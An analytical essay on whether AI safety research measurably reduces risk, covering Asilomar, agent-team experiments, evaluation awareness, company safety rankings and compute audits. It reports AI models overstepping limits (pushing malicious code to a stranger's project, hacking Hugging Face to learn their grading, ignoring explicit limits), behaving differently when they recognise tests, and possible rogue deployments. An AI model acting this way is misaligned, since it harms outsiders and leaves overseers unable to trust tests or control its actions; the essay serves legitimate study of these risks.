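Biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another in the early 1970s. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to give a human gut bacterium DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg held off, and in 1974 he and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried them most.

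About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if precautions matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. The safety work came before any harm, and research funders and laboratories paid for special equipment and accepted delays to experiments.

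The feared epidemic from gene splicing never came. A low baseline risk explains this better than precautions do. The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s, while the technique spread to thousands of laboratories. If the rules had been preventing great harm, some of that harm should have appeared when they were loosened. Containment could also fail, as it did in 1978, when smallpox from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a photographer who worked in the same building.

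In the late 1970s, NIH scientists also tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into gut bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The altered bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself.

The good safety record comes from ordinary gene splicing. The NIH relaxed its rules first where the results were reassuring and kept them for dangerous organisms, so this record doesn't show that someone could safely make a deadly virus more contagious.

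People who doubt that AI is dangerous can cite Asilomar as a case where distinguished scientists warned of a risk that turned out to be tiny, but those who worry about AI can reply that the biologists paused before anyone was hurt, that the pause lasted only months, and that research then showed which rules they could drop. Berg and his colleagues had an easier task than AI developers do, because few laboratories could do the work and most depended on public grants.

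### Learning from failures that people survive

Aircraft, cars and reactors became safer largely because people remained to study the accidents. A Comet crash killed everyone on board, but it did not harm the investigators, the manufacturer or the next day's passengers. The main limit of LeCun's comparison is that it depends on people surviving an accident to learn from it.

Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of a serious accident each year, and engineers halve the risk after every accident. After three accidents the risk is 1.25% a year. If the first accident kills everyone, nobody is left to make those improvements. The risk stays at 10% a year until that accident, which has a 65% chance of happening within ten years.

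LeCun argues that AI's early failures will be survivable. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, expect it to spread slowly enough for people to correct mistakes. Developers have already learned from models that flattered users or cheated on tests. If the faults that could lead to catastrophe first appear in similarly mild forms, the history of aviation gives good reason to expect progress.

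Pessimists reply that the worst failure may not happen in a mild form first, or that people may not recognize the warning if it does. Davis-Besse supports the second point, because a harmless version of the accident had already happened there and the industry failed to learn from it.

Safety work done in advance can also determine whether a failure is survivable. The designers of the containment building at Three Mile Island only had to assume that something might go badly wrong. They didn't need to predict the stuck valve involved in the accident there. An AI developer that relies on learning from mistakes still needs some equivalent protection, and has to fund it before the first serious mistake.

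### Which examples people choose

People tend to abandon or restrict technologies that stay dangerous, so anyone who draws examples only from technologies in everyday use will find that early fears usually proved excessive. Jet airliners are a natural example of a technology that became safe, because people still use them. A fuller history would include passenger airships, which airlines gave up on after a series of disasters.

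Pessimists can choose examples just as selectively, and leaded petrol is one such example. Doctors warned about it in the 1920s, but the United States didn't ban it for road cars until 1996. The damage was slow and spread over millions of people, and the companies that profited didn't bear it. This makes leaded petrol a better precedent for premise 4 than any plane crash.

A fair sample of past technologies would still exclude any that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to count them. Four cases would also prove little. Even if half of all powerful technologies caused human extinction, four chosen at random would all avoid it about 6% of the time, and any four that survivors could choose would have avoided it.

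## Does safety research make AI systems measurably safer?

Aviation engineers can track their progress in fatal accidents per million flights. AI has no such record for catastrophes, so researchers measure how often a system misbehaves in tests before and after they change it. Cundy and Gleave's lie detector reduced misbehavior in such tests, as did the extra training that stopped Claude models from blackmailing people.

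These results show that research can reduce a known fault in the setting where researchers look for it. Premise 3 also requires the improvement to hold in other settings and when nobody is testing the system.

### From one agent to a team

Companies now assign groups of AI agents to a single job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents still behave well when they work in a team. They compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which one copy managed the project and eight wrote code. Every model had already received its developer's usual alignment training, and no agent had a hostile role.

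In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

No program could both catch 95% of the sepsis cases and keep to the budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people, so it would miss at least half the cases. The agents had to choose between lives and money, and the researchers recorded what share of the cases the agents' programs caught.

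Teams of agents running Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, caught cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than a single Mythos agent did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The transcripts suggest why. Each programming agent finished its own part, and often no agent ran the whole program on real patient data. When agents noticed that cases had been missed, they were more likely than a lone agent to ignore them, explain them away or leave them to a colleague. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present.

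The researchers then tried to close the gap. Having the agents review each other's code didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. The table shows the estimated gain over an ordinary team, with all five models combined.

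| Set-up | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share of the gain explained by agents testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 24.1 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 62% |

The last column comes from a statistical comparison of runs in which agents did and didn't test the program, notice harm and try to fix it. The safety lead worked mostly by getting agents to do these things. The document hardly changed how often they did them. It seems instead to have made each agent more cautious in its own part of the work.

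This is good evidence that research adds something to common sense. A sensible manager would probably have added reviewers and considered the problem solved. The remedy that worked was simple to describe, but it took hundreds of trials to identify it among the plausible options.

The results were less consistent in other tasks. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles, where the most popular articles were mostly false. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap between a team and a single agent, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Even with both the lead and the document, Opus 4.6 teams scored about 8 points below a single agent, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, some for unsavoury clients such as a firm trying to get round sanctions.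 An independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 teams above those of a single agent. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from tests of a team on a different job.

Some of the gain in the sepsis task comes from caution, since any program that catches more cases also treats more people and costs more. Another Claude model classified the transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, which may have made it more likely to find neglect in the bad runs. All the models came from Anthropic, which funded the work and employs two of the four authors.

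The teams also failed through neglect. No agent wanted patients to die, whereas Cotra's argument is about systems that pursue aims their developers didn't intend and have a reason to hide them. A safety lead that shared those aims would be no protection. The experiment also doesn't measure how much a given amount of research lowers the risk of catastrophe, which had to be assumed in Gan's model.

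Restricting what agents do can conflict with protecting the people their work affects. Developers train agents to stay within their assigned task, and Narayanan and Kapoor want operators to limit what each agent may do. Both are reasonable precautions against agents overstepping, but in the sepsis teams, the same restraint left no one responsible for whether the patients lived.

### When a model can tell it is being tested

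Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It can make a safety measure look effective when the measure has not made the model safer.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of tasks when it thinks the work is real and in 2% when it thinks it is being tested. At first it recognises a fifth of tests, so researchers see misbehaviour in 16.4% of all tests. After further training it recognises nine-tenths of tests, and the measured rate drops to 3.8%. The researchers would report that they had cut misbehaviour by about three-quarters, although the model would behave just as badly as before in real use.

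METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It thought the model's ability to recognise when it was being tested might have weakened the company's alignment tests, and it pointed to misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model was very low but not negligible.

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could hack into simulated networks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI ran seven models 122 times in all, and that in ten of those runs a model took forbidden actions on the real internet. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose developer had no connection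 with the test, and it continued after an outsider warned that the code was dangerous. The project never accepted the code, and AISI found no actual harm.

In October, Anthropic and AISI published separate investigations that used different methods. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved aggressively far less often. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI said it couldn't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. Either explanation would account for the lower rate of misbehaviour, so the improvement alone isn't evidence for one over the other.

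Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access. A model that believes its targets are imaginary has less reason to hold back. Test results can therefore overstate, as well as understate, how badly a model would behave in ordinary work.

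That defence doesn't cover every case. An error in some of AISI's exercises put the intended solution off limits, and Mythos 5 tried it anyway in seven of ten such runs. A false belief about the internet can't explain why a model ignores an explicit limit. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had written to Congress that incidents of this sort were best understood as the result of a faulty set-up, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that position.

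Ajeya Cotra predicted in 2022 that training would reward models for looking good, and she now sees the same problem in alignment tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. She calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control.

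Evaluation awareness weakens some tests more than others. It is unlikely to have distorted the sepsis result much, because the agents produced a program and the researchers could count the patients it missed. The agents may have suspected they were being tested, but that could explain the gap between teams and single agents only if it affected the two differently. Tests of what a model would do with a chance to seize power are much more vulnerable, because they are meant to find out whether the model behaves well only while it is being watched.

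### Do developers that do less safety work release worse systems?

Another way to look for an effect of safety research is to compare companies. If the research makes systems safer, the companies that do the least of it should release the worst-behaved models, other things being equal.

The best-known ranking is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company did better than C− for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where an A is worth 4. At the low end, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports 0.65 for xAI and 0.47 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. The reviewers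 found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

The Index is a doubtful measure of effort. It covers governance, transparency and published policies as well as models' performance on safety benchmarks, so any match between a company's grade and its models' behaviour is partly circular. The reviewers chose their own weights. The Institute campaigns on existential risk, and several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. The Index also doesn't include what companies spend. Still, it would be surprising if the companies at the top did less safety work than those at the bottom.

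The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published an independent evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. CAISI has a mandate to assess the AI of America's adversaries, which is a reason for some caution, but the choice of test alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

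CAISI's reports on the Kimi models, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, are less useful here because they mainly measure ability. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, programming, science and mathematics. Its later work on Kimi K3 also concerned hacking, and CAISI found the model stronger at this than the best earlier model with downloadable weights. There is too little evidence on behaviour to support a ranking. It consists mainly of one researcher's impression, cited in a letter from the congressman Ro Khanna (2026) to the Commerce Department, that Kimi K3 lacked the guardrails to stop it cheating or escaping its test environment.

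The case against xAI comes from public incidents. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and praised Hitler, shortly after the company changed its instructions to make it more willing to say politically incorrect things. Around the turn of 2026, Grok made sexualised pictures of real women and of children at users' request, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it. Preventing these faults did not require a research breakthrough, because ordinary testing before release would have revealed both, and rival companies already had filters against such pictures.

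The pattern so far fits the view that less safety work leads to worse behaviour, but the most alarming incidents of 2026 involved the two companies at the top of the Index, OpenAI and Anthropic. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed malicious code on a stranger.

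Capability explains much of this. Only a skilled model can break into a well-defended system. CAISI judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the American leaders in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A weaker model might do less damage even if it is more prone to harmful behavior. The companies that do the most safety work also build the most dangerous systems, so a simple count of incidents could make safety work look harmful.

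Differences in how companies look for and report incidents also distort the count. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and missed one incident. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million more closely, and found no other case as serious. A company that never looks has nothing to report, and an outsider could mistake the lack of reports for a good safety record.

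DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run the models without the company's filters and retrain them not to refuse requests. American companies mostly keep their weights private and can add filters around the model. A difference in jailbreak results between the Chinese and American models may reflect the business decision about whether to publish weights as much as any difference in research.

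Commercial aims matter most in Grok's case. xAI promoted it as a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its rivals and changed its instructions to match. If a company wants a product that says outrageous things, the product's behaviour reflects that preference. A larger safety team would have made little difference unless it could overrule the company's choice.

These objections weaken the jailbreak comparison least. Capability is a poor explanation for the gap, because the Safetywashing study found that more capable models were no better at resisting human-written jailbreaks. Openness may account for part of it, but developers have to train models to refuse malicious requests, and the American companies had plainly done more of that training. Alibaba offers a small test of this, since it is also Chinese and also publishes weights. The Index's reviewers found its safety benchmark results stronger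 than expected and noted that it had safety staff working on the model as well as in a separate security team. Alibaba has no published safety framework, so such a framework can't be the reason its models do better.

These comparisons support the claim that safety work reduces visible faults. For example, companies that work on refusals get models that refuse more. But the comparisons provide very little evidence about whether the same companies have made a takeover less likely, because no company's model has had a realistic chance to attempt one.

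### Why METR judged the risk to be low

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report deals more directly with the danger that the spending argument is about. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that its models, as of July, carried a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

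In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects everything they do. If a model did have such misalignment, the company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than it believes.

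A hypothetical example shows why it matters what keeps a risk low. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous hidden aims, a 1% chance that it could carry them out against unprepared opponents, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The risk is 5% × 1% × 40% = 0.02%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1%, fifty times as high. If the original risk had been low because of good alignment or strong safeguards, greater capability would have raised it less.

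The review partly supports the sceptics. METR worries about loss of control more than most organisations do, yet it thought that models near the frontier in mid-2026 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Predictions that AI at this level would already be extremely dangerous were wrong. The finding also suggests that the world has some time, and Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that people have so far corrected problems as they appeared.

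However, this does not support the claim that today's modest safety effort is enough. If the models' limited capability keeps the risk low, that protection weakens as they improve, and METR's separate assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In June, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had already concluded that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. A rogue deployment falls far short of taking over the world, but it is one of the earlier steps toward it.

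Anthropic's own rating of the risk from misalignment also rose, from "very low" in its first report to "low" in its second, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document. The company's safety work presumably grew over those months, but it did not keep the risk from rising. The commentary also notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, which it had failed to notice. During such a gap, a company can keep paying for a safeguard that isn't fully working.

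METR's review was fairly light, and METR based it on Anthropic's internal version of the report without running new experiments. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part, although it made no cuts and METR says its conclusions didn't change. "Not mainly because of safeguards" is also consistent with safeguards having helped. They may have removed half the remaining risk, but METR argues that the available evidence doesn't establish that they did.

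### Can safety work make AI more dangerous?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety research could do harm. They compare AI developers to a climber. Better equipment makes a fall less likely at any given height, so the climber goes higher and the eventual fall is worse. Their argument assumes that AI systems will eventually fail, that more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. If all three assumptions hold, safety work increases the expected harm.

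A numerical example illustrates their reasoning. Suppose an AI system grows more powerful every year, any failure in the first eight years is survivable and leads people to abandon the technology, and any later failure is catastrophic. Without safety work, the system has a 50% chance of failing each year and a 0.4% chance of getting through all eight years without failing. With safety work, those chances are 10% and 43%. Because the system eventually fails in either case, safety work makes catastrophe about a hundred times more likely.

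The result depends on people giving up AI development after a survivable failure, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that they don't. After the summer's incidents, AISI cut off internet access in its hacking exercises, and Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training to improve safety, but both companies went on building more powerful models. If development continues for 20 years regardless of early failures, safety work lowers the chance of at least one failure during the 12 dangerous years from 99.98% to 72%, which is still far too high.

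One can also deny that failure is inevitable. In the example, the yearly chance of failure stays at 10%, but researchers might learn to reduce it. If they halved it every year, the chance of a failure after the eighth year would be about 0.06%, compared with 0.4% without any safety work. Safety measures would then be improving faster than the danger was growing. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that fallible people can achieve the near-perfect safety this kind of optimism requires.

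Other safety work limits the damage from a failure, as the containment building did at Three Mile Island. The three philosophers think this reply has a similar problem, because people who trust the containment may build something larger inside it. AI agents pose the same risk. A company that trusts its monitoring will give its agents longer jobs and more access, and the safety lead that rescued the sepsis teams could persuade a hospital to use such a team when it would otherwise have refused.

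The argument is most convincing for measures that hide small failures without preventing large ones, as training would if it taught a model to behave well only in tests. It is much less convincing for research that finds and publishes faults, because people can then learn about them before they cause an accident.

Capability spillover, in which safety work makes AI more capable, is a more familiar way for that work to backfire. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method in Cotra's story. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it partly to help align AI, but it also made models far more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it that November, and the investment boom followed.

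Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, defended the work in 2023, arguing that the method was simple enough for others to have found soon, that companies had strong commercial reasons to look for it, and that alignment researchers needed it as a foundation for better methods. He has an obvious interest in defending it, but his first two points are plausible. Instructions and feedback are natural things to try on a model that can already write.

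If the method did make advanced AI arrive sooner, the harm depends on how much safety researchers would have achieved in the lost time. Suppose AI arrived six months sooner, and six more months of research would have cut the risk from 20% to 19%. The method was then worth developing if it removed more than one percentage point of risk. Nobody knows how much risk the method removed or how much the extra research would have removed. If Cotra's argument about flattery is right, the method's benefit could be small for the most dangerous systems.

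A whole company can produce this kind of spillover if it stays at the frontier partly to influence its rivals, as Anthropic does. Mowshowitz quotes the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". By this reasoning, every advance in capability also counts as help for safety. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the remark better. One critic listed what Anthropic had done in the past year, including designing its own chips and signing deals for $500 billion of computing power.

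The objection applies to a company's strategy much more than to safety research in general. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't have to train a new model to find out why agent teams neglected patients, and METR doesn't build models. But both needed models that others had built, and METR needed Anthropic's permission to see its internal report.

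## What evidence would settle the question?

The dispute is largely about whether AI systems misbehave more or less as they become more capable. If AI is dangerous by default, serious misbehaviour should increase with capability when safety effort stays the same, and decrease when safety effort increases. If ordinary development makes AI safe, serious misbehaviour should decrease as capability increases, even at companies that do little safety work.

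Serious misbehaviour here means acts that could lead to a loss of control, such as deceiving supervisors, sabotaging work or bypassing security limits. Arithmetic mistakes don't count, because both sides expect better models to make fewer of them.

### Predictions that could fail

| Claim | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous by default (premise 2) | With safety effort held fixed, more capable models misbehave more | Over several generations, models with only ordinary product training misbehave less, even when they can't tell they are being tested |
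| Safety research lowers the risk (part of premise 3) | Among equally capable models, those that get more safety work misbehave less | Extra safety work makes no difference, or helps only in tests that resemble the training |
| Ordinary development makes AI safe | With little safety work, more capable models misbehave less | More capable models misbehave more unless somebody does extra safety work |

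If extra safety work turned out to achieve nothing, the argument that low investment makes AI dangerous would fail, but AI could still be dangerous. That result would not greatly surprise MIRI's leaders, who doubt that research alone can solve the problem in time.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on controls outside the model, such as monitors and restricted permissions, so their view implies that damage will stay low even if misbehaviour increases. Their view would lose support if these controls stopped fewer harmful acts as models improved.

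Researchers also have to choose between counting attempts and counting successes. Suppose a weak model tries to disable its monitor in 4% of trials and succeeds in 1% of those attempts, while a stronger model tries in only 1% of trials but succeeds half the time. The stronger model makes a quarter as many attempts, but it succeeds in 0.5% of all trials, compared with 0.04% for the weak one. An optimist could cite the drop in attempts and a pessimist the rise in successes, so both should agree on the measure before anyone runs the test.

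Even a clear trend would not show how large the risk is. Sienicki and Sienicki compare AI's capabilities with people's capacity to control it, and point out that a widening gap doesn't prove control is inadequate, since safeguards may still be stronger than needed. A constant gap may already be unsafe.

### Why spending and safety are hard to connect

Companies tend to spend more on safety where they already see danger, which can make useful work look harmful. Suppose that without safety work, model A would misbehave in 1% of tests and model B in 20%. The developer notices this early and spends five times as much on B. The work halves A's rate, to 0.5%, and cuts B's by three-quarters, to 5%. An outsider who saw only the spending and the final rates would find that the model with five times the safety spending misbehaved ten times as often.

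Work that serves both safety and capability is also hard to classify. Training on human feedback, for example, made models both more obedient and more useful. If researchers count it as safety work, almost every modern model has had a lot of it, and they have few examples of ordinary development to study. If they count it as product work, they will attribute any safety it brings to ordinary development. Two researchers who agree on every measurement could therefore reach opposite conclusions about premise 2 because they classify this training differently.

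Models may also recognise tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that this had become more common and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Researchers can work out how misleading a result might be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, and never in those it recognises. If it recognises half the tests, it misbehaves in 2% of the rest. If it recognises 90%, it misbehaves in 10% of the rest. This correction depends on an accurate estimate of how many tests the model recognises, which may not be apparent from its written reasoning.

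Nobody can observe an AI catastrophe repeatedly, and Navaie notes that researchers can't ethically test a system to failure when the failure could harm a whole civilisation. They can test for smaller failures, but this takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a fault occurs less than once in a million tasks, testers need about three million tasks in a row without it. Those tasks must also resemble real use, and Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can cover everything people might ask a general-purpose system to do.

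### What the absence of catastrophe shows

People who think AI is safe sometimes point out that it has not caused an existential catastrophe. How much this counts depends, as it did for Good's intelligence explosion, on how likely each side thought the event was by now. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if AI is dangerous by default ÷ probability of the evidence if it is safe)

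Suppose someone starts with 30% confidence that AI is dangerous by default. On that view, the systems built so far had only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, because their abilities were limited. On the rival view, the chance was 0.01%. The table shows how each of several observations, on its own, would change this person's confidence.

| Observation | Probability if AI is dangerous | Probability if AI is safe | New confidence that AI is dangerous |
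|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe so far | 99% | 99.99% | 29.8% |
| No catastrophe so far, if the dangerous view had implied a 60% chance of one | 40% | 99.99% | 14.6% |
| A good experiment finds that misbehaviour rises with capability | 80% | 20% | 63.2% |
| The same experiment finds that it falls | 20% | 80% | 9.7% |

The clean record barely helps distinguish the two views, because it is likely under both. It is evidence, though, against the prediction that systems like today's would probably destroy humanity. A single experiment on the disputed trend would distinguish the views far better, even with the one-in-five chance of a wrong answer assumed in these invented probabilities. Three independent experiments that all found misbehaviour rising would bring confidence to 96%, but experiments that share a flaw, such as tests the models can recognise, aren't independent.

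The record will become more informative as systems become more capable, but only because people will have taken a larger risk to obtain it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it was lost in 1986. Engineers neglected warnings partly because of those successes. Even if each launch had carried a 1-in-20 chance of disaster, there would have been a 63% chance of nine successes in a row.

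### Experiments with matched models

The most direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with different amounts of safety work. A research team could do this at four model sizes, with four levels of safety work at each size, including none, and give every model the same data and ordinary product training. Evaluators who didn't know which model was which would then test them all. Comparing the models with no dedicated safety work would show how the baseline changes with size.

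Training three copies of each combination, to allow for chance, would take 48 models. If each model of the largest size cost $10 million to train, and each smaller size cost a tenth as much as the next size up, training all 48 would cost about $133 million. That is less than a quarter of the documented philanthropy for AI safety in 2026. Safety work and testing would cost extra.

These models would be much weaker than the best ones, and the trend might change in more capable models, as many pessimists expect. Repeating the experiment at the frontier would cost far more and require deliberately building a powerful system without safeguards. A developer could reduce that danger by varying the safety work only after the main training, on isolated copies of a model it had already built, but it would learn nothing about safety work done earlier in training.

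The same experiment could measure how much additional safety compute lowers the rate of misbehaviour. Suppose the rate is 8% with one unit of safety compute, 6% with two and 4.5% with four, so that each doubling cuts the rate by a quarter. Sixteen units would bring the rate down to 2.5%, but reaching 0.1% would take nearly 40,000 units. A result like that would suggest that developers need a better method more than a larger budget. If each doubling instead cut the rate by nine-tenths, four units would bring it below 0.1%.

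Gan had to assume such a relation. Measuring it would be an improvement, although the measurements would cover misbehaviour in tests, and somebody would still have to argue from that to catastrophe. Researchers should also measure each kind of safety work separately, since a company could learn little about where to spend its next dollar from an average over good and useless methods.

### Comparing companies and publishing forecasts

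If developers reported their safety spending in a standard form, researchers could compare changes within each company instead of ranking companies by their totals. Suppose one company doubles the share of its spending that goes to safety and its models' misbehaviour rate falls from 8% to 5%, while a company that keeps its share constant sees a fall from 7% to 6%. The extra fall of two percentage points is a rough estimate of the effect of the additional safety work. This comparison removes fixed differences between the companies, such as culture, but it could still mislead if the first company doubled its share because it had just found something alarming.

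A rule that took effect at different companies on different dates would give better evidence, because the companies wouldn't have chosen the timing. Even then, only a handful of developers train frontier models, so one unusual company could change the result. Dean and Larsen's plan for slowing AI would also change two things at once. In their example, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, while research with little effect on capability rises from 4% to 11%. If the models then behaved better, researchers couldn't easily tell whether the extra safety work or the slower progress had caused it.

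Forecasts published in advance would make it harder for either side to reinterpret the results. A useful forecast specifies the test, the date, the judge and the probability. For example, an optimist might give a 10% chance, and a pessimist 60%, that an outside evaluator will find more sabotage in the next generation of models than in the current one. A common scoring method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the evaluator does find more sabotage, the optimist scores 0.81 and the pessimist 0.16. If not, they score 0.01 and 0.36. It would take 20 or 30 such questions to show whose picture of AI was more accurate.

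Researchers can also register their own studies in advance. Navaie registered a plan to examine at least 30 alignment papers, with a second person checking the classifications, before going beyond a ten-paper pilot. A team that has registered its measure can't switch it from attempts to successes after seeing which one supports its view.

### Auditing compute

Studies that compare companies need spending figures that outsiders can trust. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says auditors must check that the compute they can see is used as the company claims, and that the company has no other compute they can't see. Without the second check, even a perfect audit of one data centre could miss forbidden work in another.

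In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a way to do this in four steps.

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the type of work, the person or account responsible, the chips and hours used, and links to the code and data.
2. AI and human reviewers classify the jobs. They convert hours on different chips into a common unit and estimate how much compute stood idle.
3. The company publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, likely errors and descriptions of about 30 projects that it has classified as non-capability work.
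4. An independent auditor verifies the report.

Dean and Larsen count experiments on algorithms, the production of training data and the use of AI models to help with either as capability research, even when the work also improves safety. They admit that they can't define the boundary precisely, but say this matters little as long as no company can disguise work with large capability gains as something else. In a separate proposal, Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little compute as negligible. That is sensible for slowing AI down but not for measuring safety effort, because an experiment that needs little compute can produce an important safety method.

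The 30 projects would be chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute in the non-capability category were mislabelled, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 45%. Auditors would still have to recognise from its description that a project was mislabelled.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about companies that run capability research on outside computers or mislabel it, and note that both can happen without deliberate deception. They think auditors using additional checks could keep the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure.

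That is accurate enough for their main purpose. They suggest capping capability research at 15% of compute, and an auditor who was off by six percentage points could still tell 15% from 64%. It is much less useful for measuring safety research, which takes at most 4% in their example. Even if the error is 6% of the capability share, it comes to nearly four percentage points, so an audit could confirm that capability research dominated without showing whether safety research had doubled or disappeared.

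Outside experts think parts of the plan are practical. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), it is or will soon be possible to verify how much compute a developer has and how it divides it between training and running models. The methods include human auditors and records that are hard to falsify. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that outsiders could probably detect developers who split up their computing jobs to avoid regulation. Their method depends on what cloud providers can observe, so someone else would have to monitor developers that own their data centres.

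Dean and Larsen published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail. They want false reports to carry legal liability, which would give a chief executive a reason to check the numbers before signing them. No auditor has yet tested their error estimate at a real company.

### Should governments wait for better evidence?

Governments will have to make decisions before most of these studies are finished, because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

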